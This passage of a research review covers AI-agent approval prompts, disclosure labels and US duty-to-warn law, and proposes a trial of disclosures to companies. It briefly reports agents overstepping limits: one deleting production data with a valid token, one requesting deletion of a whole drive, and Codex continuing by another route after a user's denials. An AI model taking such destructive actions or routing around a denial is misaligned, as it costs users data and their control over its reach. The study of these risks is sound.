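Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about what the assistant should be able to do. Their "ask" rules later produced 56 overreach prompts for actions they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons, since an action can look more useful in context, but a prompt is a poor way to hold people to a limit they set earlier.

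Yan's result shouldn't be taken as evidence against rules in general. The four categories were broad, so "never delete" would also have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate that the user wanted gone. Some of the overreach was mild, such as an unrequested call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. No real money or data was at stake. Vendors may not improve prompts by showing fewer of them. People who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

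### Narrower choices

Li and colleagues tested a system that let users create permission rules from the approval prompt. Users could choose among several levels of permission, such as letting the agent search only the current file or anything in the surrounding folder. If the agent later tried to go beyond the chosen level, the system prompted the user again. Sixteen people used both this system and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow".

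Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when offered narrower choices and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. The saved permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, so people had fewer prompts to answer. Participants could also type rules in plain language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone else. The software enforced 45 of the 48 rules and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

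This suggests that people will make lasting decisions if the choices are specific enough. So many of Yan's participants may have fallen back on "ask" because their choices were too broad. But Li and colleagues studied only 16 people, and they report which options participants chose, not whether participants refused more harmful actions. The protection came from software that enforced the chosen boundary, so it would depend on users choosing one that was narrow enough.

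### What practitioners say they need

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of those 107 (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The experiments suggest that people are less careful than they report.

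Requests to delete made people more cautious. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain greater privileges. When an agent asked to delete files, 69.2% were less likely to agree, and 23.4% said they would never grant permission to delete. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, even though it was supposed to be working in a confined environment.

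People cared about whether they could undo an action as well as what kind of action it was. The interviewee who told the C drive story relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable, and preferred to do any necessary deletions by hand. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it can't. Such a prompt would have fit the PocketOS case, because the API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay.

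A small experiment with students also supports this. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used an agent for several tasks, and 18 wanted a preview before it sent an email. Their trust fell more after the email, which they could not unsend, than after a higher-stakes task whose result they could check before using it.

The vendor would have to be careful about which actions it calls reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) separates actions that software can reverse exactly from those that people can only compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that nobody can reverse. It argues that an undo command is enough only if the earlier data still exists, the user has the authority to restore it, somebody has checked that the recovery works, and restoring the data would not destroy later work. A prompt that said "You can undo this" when those conditions were not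 met could lead someone to approve a permanent loss.

Practitioners also wanted lasting records of what the agent had done (57.9%) and finer control over what it could access (56.1%). A record helps people investigate a deletion but comes too late to prevent it, and it isn't always enough to reveal a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed faults as on those where they found them.

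The meaning of "deny" also caused confusion. After one interviewee denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the limit they had set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid the agent from reading one password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

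Knowing about the risks in general doesn't seem to make people more careful about approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more actions this way, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about actions either.

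Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were an exception because they less often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review. This may only mean that careful people are more likely to look at diffs, but it fits the results of Hossain and colleagues because a diff gives the reviewer something specific to check.

### Features with measured support

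| Feature | Measured result | Main doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact details, the user's instructions and earlier steps | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% | Half of all requests were unsafe | Hossain and colleagues |
| A summary of the consequence | A further fall to 24.2% | The difference could be chance | Hossain and colleagues |
| An alert that interrupts | 25.0% noticed a problem, against 8.6% with a disclaimer | Conflicting group sizes | *Are You Sure?* |
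| Narrow, lasting permissions | People chose them 3.5 times as often as "Always allow" | No measure of harm prevented | Li and colleagues |
| Fewer prompts beforehand | About 17% of dangerous commands refused early on, 5% after 50 prompts | Timing may not have been random | Anthropic |
| Broad rules that include "ask" | 20 points less overreach blocked | Simulated day with nothing at stake | Yan |
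| A statement of whether the action is reversible | None | Proposed but not tested | Salerno and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for showing specific information about the action. The case for showing whether the action can be undone rests on what people say they consider, and a vendor could easily test it by adding one line to the prompts that half its users see before a deletion. Until vendors run such tests with people whose own files are at stake, deployers have little reason to rely on approval prompts to stop destructive actions that an agent's credentials allow.

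## Which disclosures change what organisations choose to deploy?

A company chooses an agent, gives it credentials and decides how to back up company data before any approval prompt appears. Those decisions determine the agent's reach and how much damage a mistake can do, so information that improves the decisions could prevent losses even if people later approve prompts without reading them. Governments have long required sellers to publish facts before a purchase, such as the nutrients in food and the fuel consumption of cars. Researchers disagree about how often such rules work, and companies may respond differently from the consumers these researchers usually study.

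### Why publishing information might work, or fail

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that the published information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. They still think disclosure can work, through what their research group, the Transparency Policy Project, calls an action cycle. Buyers learn something new and choose differently, and sellers then improve their products to win those buyers back. Both sides have to use the information in their everyday decisions. The project says the cycle can fail when people can't take the information in, companies game the system, or buyers have no real choice.

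PocketOS could have had the last problem if Railway offered no narrower token, though Crane could still have kept his token away from the agent.

The law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar are much more pessimistic about mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they attribute its failures to the politics of passing disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, most of all, readers' limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work.

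One clear success would refute the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed". For years, even sceptics thought the hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants might be one.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results as a letter grade, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but the grades now showed customers what the inspectors found.

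Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. They also reported that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had previously made no difference to revenue. The hospital figure was crucial because scores can also rise if inspectors become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, but either cleaner kitchens or more lenient grading could explain that increase.

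Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, checked the hospital figure against records from 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, and that illness was already falling from a peak in 1994. Nearby counties without new grades improved just as much. On a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 means a fall of roughly 17%, food-borne admissions between 1995 and 1999 changed as follows:

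- Los Angeles, after grading began: −0.19
- rest of Southern California, over the same period: −0.19
- difference that grading could explain: 0

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those other counties, it detected an "effect" of grading there too.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the Los Angeles rules may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, so the end of a regional outbreak is the simpler explanation for the fall.

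Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think customers and restaurants responded to the grades. The evidence that fewer people became ill is much weaker. This matters beyond Los Angeles because *Full Disclosure* used these grades as its model of simple, well-timed disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading after the original study.

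A later project with the review site Yelp also found that customers respond to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

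Evaluations of agent labels could easily repeat the Los Angeles mistake by counting how many vendors publish a label, or how many customers pick the product with the better one, without checking whether those customers lose less data. A published score also gives vendors a reason to raise the score without improving the product. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off overall because hospitals became selective about whom they treated. An agent vendor could similarly lower its published error rate by excluding difficult tasks from the test.

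### Permissions shown before the choice

The timing of information can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. In 2013, Android phones listed an app's permissions only after the user had pressed "download". *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) compared this with two alternatives. One showed the permissions on the app's description page. The other instead showed a short checklist there, called Privacy Facts, in plainer terms. In an online experiment, 366 people chose between two apps in each of six categories, and one app in each pair asked for fewer permissions. The table shows how many chose that app.

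| Kind of app | Permissions after "download" | Permissions on the app's page | Privacy Facts on the app's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Calorie tracking | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Average | 42% | 47% | 52% |

On average, showing the permissions earlier added about five percentage points, and rewriting them added another five. But the checklist did worse than the ordinary screen in two categories. In the music and flight-tracking pairs, where the apps also differed in brand or rating, most people chose the app that requested more permissions, whichever display they saw. Kelley and colleagues conclude that brand and ratings can outweigh privacy information or cancel its effect.

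In a smaller laboratory study, the same researchers found that people looked at the ordinary permissions screen for an average of 3.19 seconds, after they had already made their choice. Egelman (2012) similarly found that people were unlikely to consider permissions when they looked at one app alone. When they could compare apps side by side, 25% said they would pay $1.50 more than the $0.49 base price for one with fewer permissions.

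If every vendor described reach in the same terms, a company choosing between coding agents could compare whether each one has a sandbox by default and whether it can delete files outside the project. A company that has already signed a contract has less use for those facts, but it can still act on information about its own settings and tokens.

### Bad news and no news

Experiments with security labels for internet-connected devices show how buyers treat a product with a poor label, or with none. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 3,000 UK adults to make a series of imaginary purchases. Each person saw one kind of label, on only some of the products. The table gives the odds of choosing a labelled device relative to an otherwise identical one without a label, averaged over cameras, televisions, thermostats and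 wearables.

| Label | Odds compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Good facts (long support, no data sharing) and a security icon | 5.46 |
| Good facts | 5.21 |
| Grade A | 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Bad facts (short support, data sharing) | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

Worryingly, labels with bad facts doubled the odds that people would choose the device. People seem to have found it reassuring that the device had a label at all, and had trouble judging what the label said. Those who saw the bad facts put the chance that someone could hack the device at 55%, compared with 51% among those who saw the good facts. Grades conveyed the difference better. People estimated the chance at 63% for a device graded G and 43% for one graded A.

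The same could happen with agents. A label that read "Sandbox: off. File access: full" would be accurate, but a buyer who didn't know what was normal might just give the vendor credit for being open. A grade would be easier to interpret, but a single grade for the product could mislead buyers, because the damage the same agent can do ranges from almost none to ruinous depending on the credentials a company gives it.

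*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, found that disclosing poor security and privacy can put buyers off more than disclosing nothing. Fifty people who wanted a smart speaker chose between discount coupons for versions of a $60 model. They believed the researchers would honour one of their choices, picked at random, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. They valued the speaker with the best label $38.36 more than the one with the worst, but valued the worst-labelled speaker $22.83 less than one whose maker disclosed nothing.

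Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The worst label in the speaker study was alarming because it described a device with no access control and no security updates. People in that study also saw good and bad labels together, while Johnson and colleagues showed each person only one kind.

The speaker result also contradicts a well-known economic theory, which Jin and Leslie discuss, that sellers will disclose their quality without a law if they can prove it at no cost. The best seller discloses first. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse, so the next best discloses too, and eventually only the worst stays silent. But this depends on buyers being suspicious of silence, and 15 of the 50 people in the speaker study said they assumed an unlabelled device was much like the others on the market. A seller with bad practices therefore did better by saying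 nothing, and Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend making labels compulsory.

Compulsory labels would still need careful wording. In an earlier part of the same study, 60% of participants' definitions of "no access control" were wrong. Most of those participants thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device, when it meant that the owner couldn't control who used it. A customer might misread an agent's "full access" setting as badly.

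These effects are probably overestimated. An earlier survey of 1,371 people by the same team, *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, found that labels changed people's perception of a device's risk more than their willingness to buy it. The researchers expected even those effects to shrink in a real shop, where other information also draws buyers' attention.

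Asking buyers what they want on a label isn't a reliable way to design one. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 500 participants at first expected detailed labels to help them more, but moved towards simpler ones after using the labels to compare products. Experts may also ask for too much. The device label developed from *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study with 22 specialists, had 47 items across two layers.

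### Labels that sellers write themselves

A clear, compulsory label can still be false. Apple requires App Store developers to fill in a privacy label, and *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data the apps sent. According to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), *Lalaine* found that 67% of the labels were inconsistent with the app's behaviour, and that most of the apps did not fully disclose what they collected or why.

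*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* also describes a much larger comparison, this one between labels and privacy policies. Of the apps that had both, 88% showed possible discrepancies. This is weaker evidence of false labels because the policy could be wrong instead, or could be broader than the label. A study of 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the labels found that the labels had not changed what the apps did with data.

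Developers have a motive to understate what their apps collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research in which apps lost demand when their labels disclosed that they collected sensitive information. So some users read the labels and act on them, as Fung and colleagues would hope, but developers can win those users back by leaving sensitive data off the label. All of these audits date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how accurate Apple's labels are today.

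Outsiders could check part of an agent's label in the same way. A tester could install the agent on a disposable machine and find out whether the sandbox is on, whether a command can delete files outside the project, and whether the undo feature restores them. But a tester couldn't check a particular company's credentials and backups this way.

### Companies as buyers

The people in these experiments were choosing apps for a phone or devices for a home. Companies have some advantages over them, since they can pay someone to read a long document, question the vendor and refuse to sign until they get answers. But companies also divide the decision. One team may choose the agent and another approve it, while a developer who reads neither team's documents creates the token that determines the agent's reach.

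*SAFER* (2020) comes closer to this situation, as it studies how security affects the choice of connected devices, both private and business, inside a multinational organisation. It adapted questions from earlier interviews with 24 consumers, most of whom had not considered security before buying. Those who had looked for security information called it "difficult or impossible to find". *SAFER* replaced the paper labels from those interviews with a system that assesses a device's risk. However, connected devices don't take actions with a company's credentials, so even good evidence about them would apply only partly to agents.

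Many companies send software vendors a security questionnaire, which could cover all six items a deployer needs. But the vendor writes the answers and has the same motive to understate as an app developer. Certificates such as SOC 2 involve an independent auditor but don't cover an agent's error rate. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, can help a company find one with a known flaw, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent used a valid token.

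Default settings are more promising because they work even if nobody reads anything. But a company's administrators may quickly change a default that slows down their developers.

None of the label studies tests whether a questionnaire, certificate, ingredient list or default changes the access a company gives an agent. The 2026 experiments and surveys on approval prompts don't test this either, because they cover people who were already using an agent. Claims that a particular document improves companies' choices therefore rest on analogy with consumers.

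### An experiment with real deployers

A randomised trial could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would recruit companies that were about to install a coding agent and assign each one at random to receive one of three disclosures:

- **Long document:** the vendor's usual documentation and the model's system card.
- **Reach label:** a one-page summary of the six items a deployer needs, from the agent's default reach to the effect of each setting.
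- **Preview:** a list, computed from the company's own credentials, of what the agent could delete there and which backups would survive.

The preview for PocketOS might have read, "A token in this folder can delete your production volume and the backups inside it." To produce that warning, software would have to find the tokens on the company's machines, and each cloud provider would have to report what its tokens allow.

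Some evidence suggests the preview will work best. Carnegie Mellon University describes a field study in which phone users received privacy "nudges" about their apps. Over eight days, they reviewed their permissions 69 times and blocked 122 additional permissions on 47 apps. But they were managing their own phones, and blocking an app's permission is much easier than replacing a token that a live service depends on.

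The trial should assign disclosures to whole companies rather than individual developers, because colleagues share tokens and talk to each other. Everyone would see their disclosure just before connecting the agent to any data. After 30 days, the researchers would record the permissions the agent held, the backups the company had successfully restored as a test, and the losses in a simulation.

The simulation would not delete anything. A program would go through the company's databases and folders and count each one as lost if the agent's credentials could delete it and no tested backup lay beyond the agent's reach. Take an invented company with eight databases:

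- the agent can delete 5, and 3 of those have a tested backup it can't reach: 2 lost
- after the company narrows the token, the agent can delete 2, and 1 of those has such a backup: 1 lost

Asking people whether they understood the disclosure would be a poor substitute for measuring what they deploy. Google's redesign of Chrome's security warning changed users' behaviour but did little to improve their understanding, and device labels changed people's sense of risk more than their wish to buy. The researchers should also measure how much useful work the agent completes, since a company could otherwise score perfectly by giving it no access at all. A second check after 90 days would show whether developers had widened the agent's permissions again.

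The trial would have to be fairly large. If 60% of companies with the long document left the agent able to delete production data, and a better disclosure reduced this to 40%, researchers would need about 100 companies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Correcting for comparing all three groups with each other would raise that to about 130. To detect a reduction to 50%, they would need nearly 400 per group even without the correction. A vendor with thousands of business customers could recruit that many, but outside researchers should measure the results because the vendor has an interest in them.

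The hardest problem is ethical. Researchers would want to scan every company's credentials at the start to compare the groups fairly, but they would then know about dangers they were hiding from two-thirds of the participants. They could instead scan only the preview group at first and the others on day 30, and give each company its results as soon as it is scanned. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average without an initial scan of all three.

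If the one-page label reduced simulated losses as much as the preview did, vendors could help their customers cheaply and soon. If only the preview worked, cloud providers would have to let software look up what each token can destroy, because better documents from vendors would not be enough.

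## When must a seller warn, and what makes a warning adequate?

Sellers in the US have a duty to warn, which means they must tell users about a product's foreseeable dangers and how to avoid them. When a product sold without a warning injures someone, a judge or jury has to decide whether the seller should have given one and whether it would have made any difference. Judges have worked out most of the rules case by case, and the rules differ between states. The leading cases nearly all concern physical injury.

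### What a claimant must prove

Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarised the case law as a set of rules. Under section 2(c), a missing or poor warning can make a product defective even if the product works exactly as its maker intended. NYU Law's *Products Liability* (2014), a set of course notes, reproduces the test, which has two parts:

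- "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm
- "the omission of the instructions or warnings renders the product not reasonably safe"

A seller therefore doesn't have to warn about everything that could go wrong. The word "reasonable" also brings the test close to ordinary negligence, a failure to take proper care. Writing for New York's highest court in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig.*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2016) said that a failure-to-warn claim is in practice the same whether the claimant calls it negligence or strict liability (liability without fault).

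To win, the claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. The seller knew or should have known of the danger, and owed a warning to people in the claimant's position.
2. The seller gave no warning, or gave an inadequate one.
3. An adequate warning would have prevented the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind for which the law allows compensation.

In New York, a judge decides whether the evidence could support a duty to warn, and a jury usually decides the rest. Claims about obvious dangers often fail at the first step, because a warning would only tell people what they already know. One New York court found no duty to warn people against diving headfirst into a pool four feet deep.

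### Warning of a safer way

A meat grinder is obviously dangerous too. In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently moved to the United States, had been working in a supermarket for a week when a grinder caught his hand. Hobart Corporation had sold the machine with a safety guard, but someone had removed it while Liriano's employer owned the machine. The grinder had no warning to keep the guard on. Hobart had sold it before it started putting that warning on new grinders. It started doing so in 1962, according to *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), a law review article critical of the case.

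Hobart's first defence was that somebody else had altered its product. Under New York law, a maker isn't liable for a defective design if a later owner made the product unsafe by substantially altering it. But in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that someone injured by the altered product can still sue for failure to warn. A maker can't reasonably be expected to design a machine that nobody can alter, but a warning costs much less, and the maker is better placed than its customers to learn how people modify and misuse the product.

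The case then returned to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had to decide whether the danger was too obvious to need a warning. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), the court compared two road signs. "Danger-Steep Grade" is of little use to a driver who can see the hill, but "Steep Grade Ahead-Follow Suggested Detour to Avoid Dangerous Areas" is useful however steep the road looks, because it tells the driver about another route. Similarly, a worker who knows that grinders are dangerous may not know that guards exist, that they come with the machine, or that nobody should use the machine without one. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Liriano.

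Judge Newman agreed with the result but pointed out a weakness in the comparison. A driver can take the detour, but a new supermarket employee may have no other grinder to ask for.

The jury assigned only 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the employer. A second jury found Liriano himself one-third at fault. If the other two-thirds was split as before, Hobart's share of the total fault was about 3%.

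Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a partner in a law firm, argue that the decision creates a strange new duty to tell people that a product is safer with its safety features on. They also expect the decision to lead to more warnings about obvious dangers. Newman had acknowledged an odd incentive to leave guards off, since a maker that never fitted one might escape liability. But he doubted that makers would act on it when a cheap notice would protect them.

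A later New York decision limited the damage that Bowbeer and Killoran feared. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1999), a claimant tried to rely on *Liriano* after someone had modified a different machine. The Appellate Division rejected the argument, stressing that Hobart, the manufacturer in *Liriano*, had known that users routinely removed its guards.

### Approved wording can still be inadequate

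In 1973, when Carole MacDonald was 26, her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho Pharmaceutical's contraceptive pills. The dispenser carried a warning, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required, that the most serious known side effect was "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal". A booklet added that clots could damage vital organs such as the brain, but neither the dispenser nor the booklet used the word "stroke". In 1976 she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue and left her permanently disabled.

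MacDonald testified that she hadn't known the clots could cause a stroke, and that she wouldn't have taken the pills if she had. A jury found in her favour, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The highest court in Massachusetts reinstated it in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (Justice Abrams, 1985).

Ortho argued that it had followed the FDA's labelling rules. Abrams replied that compliance is evidence of proper care but isn't conclusive. The FDA's commissioner had said that state law determined when a company was liable for failing to warn. But federal law overrides failure-to-warn claims for some other products, so official approval can sometimes protect a seller.

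A jury can find a warning inadequate because of the facts it gives, its wording or how the seller delivers it. Quoting an Ohio case, Abrams wrote that a warning may be "unduly delayed, reluctant in tone or lacking in a sense of urgency". MacDonald's jury could reasonably have thought that "abnormal blood clotting" did not make the danger clear to an ordinary reader. It could also have thought a woman who accepted a small risk of death might still have refused a risk of permanent disability.

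This fits the experiments that Wogalter and colleagues cite, in which people took more care when a warning spelled out the consequences. But jurors always know which injury occurred, so it's easy for them to think of a word the warning should have included.

### The cost of one more warning

One night in January 1985, Eugene Cotton was looking after propane heaters on a building site in Virginia. His employer had told him to close the valves on used gas cylinders, but that night he left them open. Escaping gas caught fire and burned him severely. Investigators found the valves wide open on 35 cylinders that still contained gas. Cotton's lawyers said the warning was missing four items.

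The cylinders' labels warned that the gas was flammable. A pamphlet from the supplier, Buckeye, also told users to keep the valves closed and to store spare cylinders outside. Cotton argued that the label itself should have warned that propane could explode and that a seemingly empty cylinder might still leak gas, and should have told users to shut the valves and not to keep cylinders in unventilated areas.

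The jury agreed with him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Company*, Judge Williams (1988) upheld that decision for a federal appeals court. He wrote that adding a few words to a label looks trivial after an accident, but the main drawback is the demand on the reader's time and attention: "The inclusion of each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item." To judge Buckeye's label fairly, the court had to imagine it with Cotton's four additions and every other warning of equal value, since Buckeye couldn't have known which accident would happen.

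Williams cited no experiments on this point. The evidence Andrews reports on short disclosures supports Williams, but people approved fewer harmful actions when shown the longer prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. Extra information evidently doesn't always defeat its purpose, at least when people have been told to study it. Rheingold and Feinglass argue that courts would struggle to measure information overload, that another warning costs very little, and that juries can judge these cases under the traditional rules. Rheingold's work as a trial lawyer may influence that view, but Williams did rely on a harm that nobody had measured.

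Williams approved of Buckeye's combination of a short label and a longer pamphlet. That is sensible if people see both. The pamphlet was on a noticeboard at Cotton's site, but hardly any Chrome users clicked the link for more detail about a security warning.

### Whom the seller must warn

Sellers often deal with someone other than the person at risk. Prescription drug makers, for example, normally have to warn only the doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary" because the doctor understands the risks and chooses the treatment.

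This rule would have defeated MacDonald's claim, because the jury found that Ortho had warned her gynaecologist adequately. Abrams made an exception for contraceptive pills because healthy women usually decide for themselves whether to take them and may see the doctor only once a year, so they need written information to consult between visits. Justice O'Connor dissented, noting that all but one of the courts that had considered contraceptive pills had applied the ordinary rule. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999), which concerned a contraceptive implant, New Jersey's highest court made a broader exception, holding that a company that advertises a drug directly to patients can't rely entirely on their doctors to warn them.

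In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer did not have to warn trained professionals about dangers they knew or should have known. An air-conditioning technician had sued over a toxic gas that forms when heat reaches the refrigerant during repairs. He held a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency and worked on commercial systems, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis's description of an earlier ruling in the case. The test is what people with that training should know, so a technician who had never learned about the gas would still lose.

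The court worried about excessive warnings, as Williams had. Bexis, a legal blogger, quotes the court's prediction that requiring warnings for everyone would invite "mass consumer disregard and ultimate contempt for the warning process". Experts may well ignore a label that tells them what they learned in training. But professionals also forget things, and under this rule the technician bears the loss.

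When a product reaches the user through an employer or a manufacturer, the seller may also be able to rely on that company to instruct the user. Williams's second reason for ruling for Buckeye was that it could reasonably rely on Cotton's employer to instruct its workers. The employer had its own safety department and a good safety record, and it had turned down Buckeye's offer of training, saying it already knew how to handle propane.

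California's Supreme Court set out the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer that used it to make pipes. William Webb handled the pipes at a supply company and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The court held that a supplier can fulfil its duty in two steps:

1. It gives the buyer an adequate warning, or sells to a buyer that it knows is aware of the specific danger or should be.
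2. It actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to warn the people who will use the product.

Special Electric lost. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos in general, but the evidence did not show that it knew how much more dangerous this type was, or that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to pass on a warning. A supplier therefore can't excuse a failure to warn just by showing that its customer is large and experienced.

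### Dangers that arise from a combination

A harmless product can become dangerous when a customer combines it with another company's product. Abdus-Salaam's opinion covers two cases against Crane Co., which sold valves for steam pipes to the US Navy and General Motors. In hot, high-pressure systems, the valves needed seals and insulation, which wore out and normally contained asbestos. Ronald Dummitt, a Navy technician, and Gerald Suttner, a pipe fitter, replaced these parts many times, breathed in the dust and developed mesothelioma.

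The harmful parts came from other manufacturers, but the court held that the valve maker had to warn about the danger of combining its product with another if it knew of the combined use, could reasonably foresee it, and its product needed the other one to work as intended. The duty applies even when a safe alternative exists, if that alternative would cost far more than ordinary customers could afford.

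The company had specified asbestos seals in its drawings, sold the valves with them and promoted a material for making replacements. It was also well placed to warn, because a valve stays in use for years and outlasts its seals. Abdus-Salaam added that users rarely know enough about both products to predict what will happen when they combine them.

The court had earlier ruled the other way in a case where a wheel rim holding a Goodyear tyre exploded and killed a man. The tyre fitted many other rims, and Goodyear hadn't made or sold the faulty rim or profited from its sale.

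The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), another case about Navy equipment and asbestos. Some manufacturers had delivered pumps and turbines without asbestos, which the Navy added later. They argued that they had no duty to warn about parts they hadn't supplied. The sailors' families argued that a manufacturer should have to warn whenever it could foresee the use of a dangerous part. By six votes to three, the court chose a rule between these two positions. A manufacturer must warn if:

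- its product requires the other part
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise this

A product can "require" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, if the product originally contained a similar part that would need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it. The decision applies to federal maritime law, so state courts don't have to follow it.

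A company can owe a large sum even when other companies are also responsible. The jury in Dummitt awarded $32 million and put 99% of the liability on the valve maker, though the parties later agreed to reduce the award to $8 million. The jury in Suttner assigned the same company 4% of a $3 million award.

### Dangers discovered after the sale

The grinder that injured Liriano was more than 30 years old. If sellers had to consider only what they knew on the day of sale, they could ignore decades of accident reports. Section 10 of the Restatement instead requires a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

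- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- It can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

These conditions are much easier to meet if the seller has a list of customers and a way to contact them. A shop that sold a hammer for cash ten years ago would have difficulty meeting them.

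Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) reports that many states recognise a post-sale duty to warn, through court decisions, statutes or both. New York's highest court recognises one, and so does New Jersey, except for dangers so obvious that foreseeable users would know of them, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. Other states have been slower to decide. New Hampshire's Supreme Court had never directly ruled on the question by 2012, so the U.S. District Court there had to predict how it would rule.

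### Would the claimant have heeded a warning?

A claimant who proves that the seller should have warned must still show that the missing warning caused the injury. This is difficult because nobody can observe how someone would have responded to a warning that didn't exist.

Sometimes the claimant's own evidence is enough to show that a warning would have changed what he did. Dummitt testified that he would have worn a mask if he had seen a warning. His account was believable because he regularly read equipment manuals and was responsible for passing safety warnings on to other technicians. Cotton's evidence was much weaker. He said the word "explosive" would have made him more careful, but he already knew that propane could burn him and had ignored a direct instruction to close the valves.

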